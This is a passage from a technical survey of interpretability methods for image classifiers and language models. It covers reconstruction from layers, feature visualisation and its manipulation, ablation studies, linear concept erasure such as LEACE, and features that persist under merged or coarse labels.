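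### Detail that comes from the decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox gave a clear example of a decoder adding information. They computed hand-designed edge features from greyscale pictures, which contain no colour, and trained a decoder to output the colour originals. The decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but it sometimes produced the wrong colour.

Later decoders produced sharper pictures, which makes such additions harder to notice. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) notes that a decoder can satisfy some training losses with any natural-looking image that roughly fits a blurry prediction.

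*Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) shows that reconstructed pictures can look realistic without being accurate. It decodes pictures from DINOv3, a vision model trained without class labels. Using a deep layer instead of a shallow one lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 30.25 to 19.87 decibels, making the squared pixel error about eleven times as large. Yet FID, which measures how closely a set of pictures resembles real ones (lower is better), rose only from 1.96 to 2.65. In a reconstruction from a related model, DINOv2, a hat changed colour.

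A linear probe classified images with 77.7% accuracy from the deep layer and 23.2% from the shallow one, so a layer can hold readable class information even when it is poor for restoring pixels.

Some image detail can be recovered without a pretrained image generator. *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructed pictures from the classifier VGG19 after heavily disturbing its activations. In the lower and middle layers, the reconstructions stayed within a correlation distance (one minus the correlation) of 0.1 of the originals, even when the activations had moved by 0.7. The information in these layers is therefore highly redundant.

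### Comparing a classifier with an autoencoder

A reconstruction may be blurry because of the decoder rather than the layer. To address this, Schneider and Vlachos introduce a method called ClaDec in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022). They train a decoder on a layer of a frozen classifier and compare it with an ordinary autoencoder of the same design, whose encoder learns to preserve the image instead of predicting the class. If both blur the logo on a shirt, the decoder may be the cause, but if only ClaDec blurs it, the difference comes from the classifier.

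They also trained new classifiers on each set of reconstructions to see which set was more useful for recognising the class. The table gives their results for VGG-11, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-100.

| Layer, counted from the output | Pixel loss, ClaDec | Pixel loss, autoencoder | Accuracy on ClaDec pictures | Accuracy on autoencoder pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 31% | 37% |
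| 2 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 41% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 43% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 48% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 49% | 43% |

Except at the last layer, ClaDec's reconstructions were less faithful but easier to classify. This may be partly because the original classifier was trained on labels, which can make the reconstructions resemble typical members of the predicted class. For example, when the classifier mistook a handwritten 9 for a 7, the reconstruction looked like a 7.

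Training the classifier also made the original pictures harder to restore. In another experiment, ClaDec's pixel loss (on a different scale) was 5.4 for an untrained classifier, 6.6 after four passes through the data and 6.1 after 64. Over the same period, the accuracy of new classifiers trained on the reconstructions rose from 85% to about 90%.

Schneider and Vlachos then asked 59 people, most of whom knew nothing about deep learning, to compare pictures of clothes with ClaDec's reconstructions from the second-to-last layer of VGG-11. Each person described five pairs, which gave 295 answers. They mentioned shape in 66% of the answers, a specific feature in 40%, colour or grey tone in 29%, pattern or texture in 24%, and a logo or brand name in 15%. When people mentioned the overall shape, they nearly always said it was preserved.

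The researchers judged 98% of the answers valid, so people can describe what changed. But the instructions had mentioned shape, texture and grey tone, which may have prompted those answers. Participants also did not see the autoencoder's pictures for comparison.

ClaDec's decoder is trained to minimise pixel error, so it may leave out a small detail even when that detail decides the class. Schneider and Vlachos therefore go too far when they conclude that details missing only from ClaDec's pictures are irrelevant to the classifier. When they instead trained the decoder only to make the original classifier give the right answer, people could no longer recognise the pictures, but new classifiers trained on them were more accurate than before.

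### Turning one unit up and down

An image generator can also show how a picture changes as a single unit's activation changes. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) used StyleGAN-XL, which creates pictures of ImageNet classes from an internal code. They generated 5,000 pictures for each of several classes and recorded the activations of the 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the generator's code from these activations.

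To study a unit, the researchers changed its activation, predicted the new code and generated the corresponding picture. One unit controlled the size of a mushroom's cap across several kinds of fungi. Others controlled colour or the length of a dog's snout. Because the rest of the picture stays similar, this method describes a unit more specifically than a label based on the pictures that activate it most.

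Wehrheim and colleagues also gave the altered pictures to the classifier. Varying one unit strongly affected the probabilities for four of five dog breeds, but not for border collies, and sometimes changed the predicted breed. This shows that the classifier responds to the visible change, but the response may not depend on that unit, because a longer snout changes the activations of many units.

The regression may also link a unit to features that merely occur together in the generated pictures. So far, the method works only on generated pictures and does not extend to vision transformers.

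### How much of its input each layer preserves

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) reconstruct each layer's input instead of the original image. This separates the effect of one layer from that of the layers before it, and requires no image generator.

They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet, ResNet18, ResNet50, DenseNet121, SqueezeNet 1.1, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. At each layer, they took one small input patch from each of 48,000 pictures, using 40,000 to fit a decoder and 8,000 to test it. The main decoder was linear and received only the layer's output for that patch. They measured recoverability by *R*², the share of the variance in the test patches that the decoder explained.

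In layers whose filters cover more than one position, recoverability usually fell with depth. In seven of the networks, it dropped from about 1.0 in the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. In MobileNetV2 it fell only from 0.99 to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer.

Spiridonov and colleagues found a more consistent predictor of recoverability than depth. They counted the independent directions that explained 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, and divided this count by the number of output units. Recoverability tended to fall as this ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91. For example, four ResNet50 layers of the same shape had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

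To measure the effect of training, they replaced each layer's weights with random ones but kept its input the same. They included four more networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, for a total of 13. On average, trained weights preserved less than random ones in 10 of the 13. The differences ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

The small differences reflect opposing effects. Giving random weights the same directions (singular vectors) as the trained weights raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying how strongly the trained weights scale each direction lowered it in all 13, and so did making units activate as rarely as they do in the trained network. No single property explained the difference in every network.

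Recoverability also varied with the classification task. In the last layer of VGG16, it was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. For ResNet18, the values were 0.93 and 0.49. The average gap between the two tasks was nearly the same with random weights, so the gap comes mainly from the inputs that reach each layer.

These numbers are lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input. But in 18 of 20 cases, the difference between trained and random weights had the same sign with the largest decoder as with the linear one.

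A recoverability of 0.3 does not mean that 70% of the picture is gone, because neighbouring patches overlap and a layer's outputs at other positions also contain information about the same patch. For example, a layer with 3 by 3 filters and 128 input and output channels reduces 1,152 numbers to 128 at each position, but its full output can have as many numbers as its full input. *R*² also gives more weight to properties that vary strongly. In a test with simulated patches, it sometimes ranked trained and random weights in the opposite order from the exact amount of information they preserved.

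### Pictures that excite a unit

Feature visualisation uses a similar search to find a picture that activates one unit as strongly as possible. Researchers often use the picture to work out what the unit detects, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that it can be completely misleading.

Researchers built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised picture shows a doughnut. A small added classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimised picture, and switches the unit between a feather signal and a doughnut signal. When they altered every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer this way, its accuracy on ImageNet only fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method relies on optimised pictures usually producing much higher activations than photographs. With it, they made all 512 units of a ResNet-50 layer produce nearly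 the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

Someone has to build such tricks deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. They optimised pictures for the output units, whose classes are known, and compared the activations these pictures caused with those caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the network, activations from an optimised picture of a class resembled those from photographs of that class about as much as activations from photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity increased only in the last third.

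A unit's most and least activating pictures also don't determine how it responds to other pictures. Suppose one unit's activation equals the share of the picture that is yellow, while another's stays at 0 until the picture is 99% yellow and then rises steeply to 1. Both have the same most and least activating pictures, but a half-yellow picture gives 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the two extremes can't guarantee a better prediction of a unit's other activations than always guessing the midpoint.

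Supporters of feature visualisation can reply that they never meant it to be used alone. Chris Olah and colleagues, who developed the version that Geirhos and colleagues tested, wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They later recommended combining it with other methods, including real pictures that activate the unit. Geirhos and colleagues agree that it is useful for suggesting hypotheses, though not for confirming them. Their proof describes only the worst case. It applies to trained networks, but it doesn't show how often their units behave this way. The comparison with photographs is a stronger objection, although it covered only the output units of one network.

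Another argument for optimised pictures is that they show what causes a unit to respond. Photographs that activate a dog unit may also contain grass, so they don't show whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. In their summary for the Brendel Group, they conclude that the pictures convey less causal understanding than researchers had thought, but that the method still has "an important place" in the field.

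## Removing units and directions to see whether the network uses them

Ablation tests whether a network uses the information that probes and reconstructions find in a layer. A researcher sets a unit's activation to the same value, usually zero, for every image and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The researcher then measures how much worse the network classifies.

In the made-up layer of tabbies, huskies, taxis and buses, for example, the activations for the four classes were (3, 0), (0, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the final layer's scores were 3*a* − 4.5 for tabby, 3*b* − 4.5 for husky, *a* − 0.5 for taxi and 0 for bus. If we set unit 1 to zero, the network classifies tabbies and taxis as buses, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. If we instead set the unit to 1, its average activation, the network classifies tabbies and buses as taxis. Accuracy is again 50%, but now the classification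 of buses seems to depend on unit 1 and the classification of taxis does not.

### Do selective units matter?

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether the units with the clearest class preferences matter most to a network's performance. They switched off one unit at a time in three networks and compared the rise in test loss with the unit's class selectivity.

Morcos and colleagues found that in a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's class selectivity was almost unrelated to its importance to the network (rank correlation 0.095). In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that research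 focused on highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units might even harm the network. However, they measured selectivity only for classes and noted that units selective for other features might behave differently.

They also found that networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as more units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, the five that did best on new pictures lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst.

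Several Network Dissection researchers replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides damage to particular classes. In an AlexNet trained on 365 types of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers the average by just 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

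Looking at the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. As a comparison, the researchers also removed random directions from the same layer, and the worst-affected class usually lost less. In another test, they removed the five units that mattered most to a class, and that class lost about 28 points on average. Removing random units made almost no difference.

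The two papers' results are compatible. In the AlexNet, too, removing selective units lowered overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones, but it lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more. How well a unit matched a human concept also predicted the drop for that class, though less strongly.

### Four units for ski resorts

Bau and colleagues extended this approach to groups of units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training pictures. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other pictures. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses.

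| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort figures are balanced accuracies. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%.

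The ski resort result held on average across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. Units that were important to many classes also matched human concepts better than units important to one class or none. This may help explain why class selectivity is a poor guide to importance. A snow unit can be useful for several kinds of scene, which lowers its selectivity for any one of them.

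Similar results exist for sound. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) switched off 26 units that an audio model shared between classical music and jazz. This affected the model's classification of musical genres, while switching off 26 random units had no effect.

### How ablation can mislead

A unit can seem unimportant because another unit does the same job. If two units both detect snow and the next layer needs only one of them, removing either has no effect, but removing both is harmful. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that in transformers trained to sort, removing certain components one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while removing them all together reduced it by 43.8%. Removing units one at a time can also exaggerate their importance. If the next layer needs two units together to produce a result, removing either one eliminates that result, so each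 unit seems responsible for all of it.

Ablation can also give the later layers activations they rarely or never receive in normal use, so the damage may come from the strange input rather than the missing information. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. This may be because many units are silent for most pictures, so zero is a normal value for them, unlike a constant weak signal. But *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) argues that setting a unit to zero distorts its normal distribution of activations, and proposes doing so only when the activation falls within a particular range.

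A third limitation is that ablation cannot show whether the network had to learn the feature. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that the network was trained with the unit present, so nothing in training pushed the other units to work without it. A network trained differently might not have needed the feature.

If a network's accuracy recovers when it is retrained after a removal, the network can replace what it lost. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests this by setting the largest weights to zero, holding them there and training the rest. Bau and colleagues cite research on network compression in which retraining restored overall accuracy after many units were removed. They did not retrain their own network, so their results show what it relied on before any retraining.

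### Erasing a concept from the whole layer

If a concept is spread over many units, removing a direction makes more sense than removing one unit. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this after finding that removing single units from a language model hardly changed its predictions.

Researchers developed most of these methods for language models. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. To test whether it uses a property such as part of speech, they proceeded as follows:

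1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from a layer's activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses, by projecting the activations onto the space in which its output is constant.
3. Repeat with new probes until none does appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

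One control removed as many random directions as had been removed to erase the property, to measure the damage from removing directions of any kind. A second control gave the model the correct value of the erased property and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could account for the damage.

The table shows some of the results for BERT's last layer. In this test BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

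| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, well above the 59% from guessing, but erasing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. The information was clearly decodable but not used, at least at this point in the model. When BERT could not see the word, the same kind of erasure lowered its accuracy by slightly less than one point. Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but they compared only six properties, so they could easily have missed a correlation.

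BERT has only 768 activations per word in each layer, so removing 585 directions destroys much information besides parts of speech.

### Removing as little as possible

Belrose and colleagues describe a more precise method in *LEACE* (2023). They prove that, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the concept.

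One half of the proof shows that if all groups of pictures have the same average activations, a linear probe can't do better than giving the same output for every picture. The probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activations, so this average is the same for every group. With a convex loss, the average loss for a group is never lower than the loss at its average output.

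LEACE makes the average activation the same for every value of the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the directions along which they correlate with the concept, and reverses the rescaling.

The earlier example with stripes and brightness shows the difference between the two methods. Stripes added 1 to both units, and brightness added −2, 0 or 2 to unit 1. Repeated probing first removes unit 2, which separates striped from plain pictures perfectly. But striped pictures still have a higher average on unit 1, so the next round removes that unit too, which erases all the information about brightness. LEACE measures the stripes with unit 2 and subtracts them in the direction (1, 1). Striped and plain pictures of the same brightness then have identical activations, and the information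 about brightness remains.

When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information decodable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. LEACE also changed the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech. The older method did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE did only mild damage until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Linear probes decode parts of speech best from earlier layers, so a concept may matter most in a different layer from the one where it is easiest to decode.

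Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their frequency alone (2.90). The measured importance of a concept therefore depends heavily on how it is erased.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

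LEACE protects only against linear probes. Suppose we use it to erase "furry" from the made-up four-class layer. The activations become (2.5, −0.5) for tabbies, (−0.5, 2.5) for huskies and (1, 1) for both taxis and buses. Furry and non-furry pictures now have the same average, (1, 1), so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But the two units still have different values for furry things and equal values for the others, so a nonlinear readout can recover furriness perfectly.

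The final layer still classifies tabbies, huskies and taxis correctly, but it classifies buses as taxis. Taken at face value, this result would mean that the network needs furriness to recognise buses.

Information can also remain within classes. If being red raises a unit's activation for buses and lowers it equally for cars, the two effects can cancel in the overall average, but a linear probe applied only to buses could still decode the colour. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore requires equal averages within each class of the task.

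More powerful erasure methods can remove nonlinear information, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that they may also do more damage to everything else. This makes it hard to tell whether the output changed because the concept was removed or because of the other damage.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) apply concept erasure to image classifiers, including ResNet18 and VGG19. They obtain a direction for each concept from CLIP's text encoder and map it linearly into the classifier's activation space. They then search for minimal sets of concepts that are enough to preserve the prediction when they erase every other concept on their list, and for minimal sets whose erasure changes the prediction.

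Searching for sets of concepts addresses redundancy, because it can find two concepts that matter only together. For some pictures of ships, keeping only "harbour" preserved the prediction. This could mean that the classifier recognises ships by their surroundings, but CLIP's direction for "harbour" may also encode ships, since harbours usually contain them.

### Naming the directions before finding them

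Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, combine named directions with removal tests in a method called language-anchored decomposition. Earlier methods split a layer's activations into a few directions and left people to name them afterwards. Language-anchored decomposition chooses the names first. For a given class, it works as follows:

1. A language model lists 25 short visual concepts, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. The class name is not allowed, and a filter removes near-duplicates.
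2. CLIP estimates where each concept appears. The researchers draw a small red circle at one position in the picture, measure how well the result matches the phrase "a photo of pointy ears", and repeat this over a grid of positions. The scores form a matrix *S*, with a row for each position and a column for each concept.
3. They record the frozen classifier's activations at the same positions in a matrix *A*, and find the matrix *W*, with no negative entries, that minimises ½‖*A* − *SW*ᵀ‖². Each column of *W* is the direction for one named concept.
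4. For a new picture, they keep *W* fixed and find the non-negative concept strengths that best rebuild the activations. This step does not use CLIP.

They then test the directions with two scores, and higher is better for both. The insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as they add the most important concepts, and the deletion score measures how much it worsens as they remove those concepts. FACE, CRAFT and ICE are earlier methods whose directions have no names.

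| Method | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | Places, insertion | Places, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-anchored | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

FACE did better on deletion, probably because it fits its directions to the classifier's output and can use any direction that affects that output, named or not. Using more concepts narrowed the gap. With 100 per class, the language-anchored method's deletion score on ImageNet rose to 0.956.

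To check whether CLIP's concept maps mattered, Akash and colleagues let the method learn *S* as well as *W*. The rebuilt activations still gave the same predictions as the originals, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The maps therefore help find directions that the classifier depends on.

The insertion and deletion scores do not show that the names are right, because they would stay the same if we swapped the labels "pointy ears" and "whiskers". Each direction is also fitted only to pictures of one class, so it may capture part of what all those pictures have in common. Removing it would then lower the class score whatever its name. A better test would be to remove "pointy ears" and check whether the cat score falls more for cats whose ears are visible than for cats whose ears are hidden.

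The medical results show why the location of a concept matters. For an eye disease classifier, the deletion score was 0.954, compared with 0.863 for FACE. For a skin lesion classifier, it was only 0.418, although still the best of the methods tested. The concept maps mostly covered the edge of the lesion and the skin around it, so removing those concepts left the texture inside the lesion intact, and the classifier could still use it.

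Akash and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Its insertion score was 0.98, but its deletion score was 0.02. Besides a vector for each patch of the picture, the transformer has a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches in every block. The final layer uses only this token. The researchers removed concepts from the patch vectors near the end of the network, when the class token already contained information from them, and left the token unchanged. The low deletion score therefore does not show that the transformer ignores the concepts.

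The high insertion score is probably uninformative for the same reason, since the untouched class token could support the prediction almost by itself. The concept maps were also poor. The map of "large ears" for an elephant covered the whole head, although the maps of some colour concepts, such as "yellow peel" for a banana, marked the right place. Akash and colleagues conclude that transformers need a deletion test that accounts for the class token.

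### When does a response count as a representation?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept:

- *Coactivation*: the part becomes active when the input is an instance of the concept.
- *Functional role*: removing or changing the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction.

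Researchers can remove a single unit or a combination of units. Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn human concepts but doubts that they store them in single units. He points out that even the best matches shown in the Network Dissection paper had an IoU of only about 0.3, and that up to 37 units in a ResNet matched "airplane". He also notes that removing a unit in the AlexNet experiments usually had a small effect, with an average loss of around 8% for the affected class. He infers that removing all 37 units from the ResNet would probably only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes.

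The last inference is weak, because removing units one at a time doesn't show what would happen if they were all removed together. Removing 20 units together from Bau and colleagues' network almost eliminated its ability to recognise ski resorts. The 37 matching units are evidence against the idea that a single unit represents "aeroplane", but they could represent it as a group.

Leavitt and Morcos consider how to make claims about feature-selective neurons testable. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network works is too vague to test. The prediction that such units exist is testable, but finding them is little evidence of what they do. A better prediction is that accuracy will fall without them. Their strongest version makes two more specific predictions. The first is that removing a unit that responds to curves should hurt accuracy on pictures of round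 objects, in proportion to how selective the unit is. The second is that if the network relies more on the layer as a whole, removing a direction for curves that combines many units should do more damage than removing single units.

Bau and colleagues' aeroplane unit meets the coactivation condition reasonably well, since it could usually separate aeroplanes from other objects in new pictures. But this result concerns only the unit's responses. To test its functional role, a researcher could remove it and see whether the network's accuracy falls more on airfields, runways and hangars than on other scenes. Pictures of these places do not always contain aeroplanes, so the researcher could also compare pictures of the same class with and without aeroplanes. If the unit's role is to detect aeroplanes, accuracy should fall mostly on the pictures that contain them.

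The evidence that the network uses the snow unit is better, because the unit was one of the four whose removal did the most damage to "ski resort". This shows that the unit helps the network recognise ski resorts, but not that it detects snow. It might respond to any large white area, or to something else that ski resorts have in common. If it represents snow, removing it should also affect other snowy scenes, and should matter less for ski resorts photographed in summer. To find out whether the unit is special, a researcher could learn a direction for snow from the whole layer, erase it, and compare the damage with that from removing the unit.

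## Changing the labels or the loss and seeing what the features keep

Changing how a network is trained can help show whether it needed to learn a feature, which ablation can't do. Researchers relabel the same pictures, swap in different pictures under the same labels, or add a term to the loss, and then compare the resulting features. If the features still encode a distinction that no label marked, that distinction must come from the pictures and the way the network learns.

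### Ten classes under five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels, so the loss did not reward the network for distinguishing aeroplanes from dogs. Under neural collapse, the features of both classes should end up at the same point. The identifiability theorems don't guarantee that the features preserve the difference either, since the labels don't depend on it.

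Yang and colleagues tracked the features during training by calculating the average squared distance between the features of pictures from each pair of original classes. Early on, the last-layer features formed ten clusters, one for each original class. After the network reached 100% training accuracy, these clusters drew together into five, and the usual measures indicated neural collapse. But even at the end, two aeroplanes were closer on average than an aeroplane and a dog.

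To find out how much of the original classes remained, the researchers tried to recover them without using the original labels:

1. They reduced each training picture's features to two numbers with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours close.
2. Within each merged class, they divided the resulting points into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of two centres and adjusts the centres until they settle. This gave ten new labels.
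3. They trained a linear probe to predict the new labels from the full, unreduced features.
4. They tested the probe on new pictures, matching clusters to original classes in whatever way gave the highest accuracy.

The probe was right more than 93% of the time, about as often as a probe trained on the true ten labels. If the features had contained only the merged class, the clusters would have been arbitrary and accuracy would have been about 50%. t-SNE can make clusters appear in data that have none, but such clusters would not match the original classes. The researchers did specify that each merged class had two parts.

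The clusters came from the training pictures, so Hui and colleagues' earlier finding that features don't fully collapse on new pictures can't explain them. The clusters were also still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

A layer can look collapsed and still contain the original classes. In the earlier one-unit example, the activations for one class were 9.9 or 10.1, and the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them was 0.0001. If that class is "aeroplane or dog", and every aeroplane gives 10.1 and every dog 9.9, a threshold at 10 separates them perfectly. A ratio near zero shows that the differences within a class are small compared with those between classes, but a probe can use small differences if they are consistent. The features would contain nothing but the label only if the ratio were exactly zero.

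Ordinary training may not push the network all the way to collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) considers cross-entropy with weight decay on the final layer. The network can halve the final layer's weights and double the size of its features, which leaves every score unchanged but reduces the penalty. By continuing to shrink the weights and enlarge the features, it can bring the loss close to zero without collapsing.

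The surviving clusters do not appear in every network. DenseNet-121 gave similar results to ResNet-18, but a VGG network did not separate the original classes within a merged class at any stage of training. Yang and colleagues could not explain this exception, but it shows that differences between the pictures are not enough to produce the clusters, and that the network's design also matters.

### Random halves and natural groups

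Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random to make 20 labels. Nothing visible distinguishes the two halves of a class, so the network can separate them only by memorising which half each picture is in. The features again formed ten clusters early in training, then separated into 20. At the end, the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

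The most similar classes remained neighbours here, whereas full neural collapse would have spaced all 20 class means evenly. This partly answers the earlier question of whether similar classes sit close together.

How much the features keep beyond the label depends on how different the pictures are. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 using the dataset's 20 group labels, each covering five related classes. In one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together in the features, but buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from them. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. When the researchers merged the 100 classes at random, the original classes were much easier to tell apart.

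They proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and four groups of inputs that share two labels. After enough training steps, inputs from the same group have much more similar features than inputs from different groups with the same label. The proof requires the number of input dimensions to be far larger than the cube of the number of training examples. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, is far from meeting this condition. The proof also covers only the part of training when the activations are still small, so it helps explain how the clusters form more than why they survive.

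### Eight labels for a million pictures

More recently, Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, replaced ImageNet's 1,000 classes with between 2 and 64. They took the pictures' features from a pretrained network such as CLIP, found the direction in which they varied most, and split the pictures at the median along it. Each further direction doubled the number of classes, so three directions gave eight. They then trained networks from scratch on these labels, including a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

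Mehta and Bonner compared the features with human perception using 4.7 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. These judgements measure how similar people find any two of 1,854 kinds of object. Mehta and Bonner calculated the distances between the same pairs in each network's features, then correlated the two rankings of the pairs. An AlexNet-style network trained on eight classes matched the human judgements more closely than one trained on all 1,000, and more closely than any of the pretrained models they tested, including CLIP. The larger architectures showed the same pattern. Features learned from eight classes also matched recordings from the higher visual areas of humans and macaques at least as well as features learned from 1,000.

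The features of the eight-class network fell into broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, although these groups were not its labels. In the 1,000-class network, the same kinds of object were spread out more evenly. Keeping only the main directions of the 1,000-class features did not reproduce the eight-class network's agreement with the brain, so the eight-class features were not just a simplified version of the 1,000-class ones.

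CLIP-derived labels could reflect what CLIP had learned about which images belong together, so Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The network trained on these classes still agreed with human judgements better than the 1,000-class network did, though slightly less well than the one trained on CLIP-derived labels. A network trained on labels based on raw pixels agreed less well with the higher visual areas than an untrained network did.

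The eight-class features could agree better with human judgments and still contain less information about objects. Broad differences, such as those between animals and tools, may dominate both the human distances and the network's, so a network could score well even if it lost the difference between a husky and a malamute. The eight-class network agreed better with people for 82% of the kinds of object, but each of these comparisons included the object's distance to all the others, so broad differences could have dominated there too. Training a probe to predict ImageNet's original classes from the eight-class features would test directly what they keep, as Yang and colleagues did for CIFAR-10.

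In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025), networks had to sort pictures into two broad classes, each with four subclasses. Training on the eight subclasses gave higher accuracy when there were few pictures, while training on the two broad classes did better when there were many.

### When only one of several features matters

Shape, colour and texture usually occur together in photographs, so it is hard to know which of them a label depends on. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures in which they controlled which properties occurred together. One set showed ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures, in every combination. In another, many copies of a small letter formed a large one, such as an H made of small S's. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify only one of the properties, then fitted linear probes for all of them in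 the upper layers.

Probes could decode many properties before any training. They decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. They also identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

Training made the labelled property easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already 100%. Hermann and Lampinen describe the irrelevant properties as partially suppressed, because they became harder to decode than in the untrained network but could still be decoded above chance.

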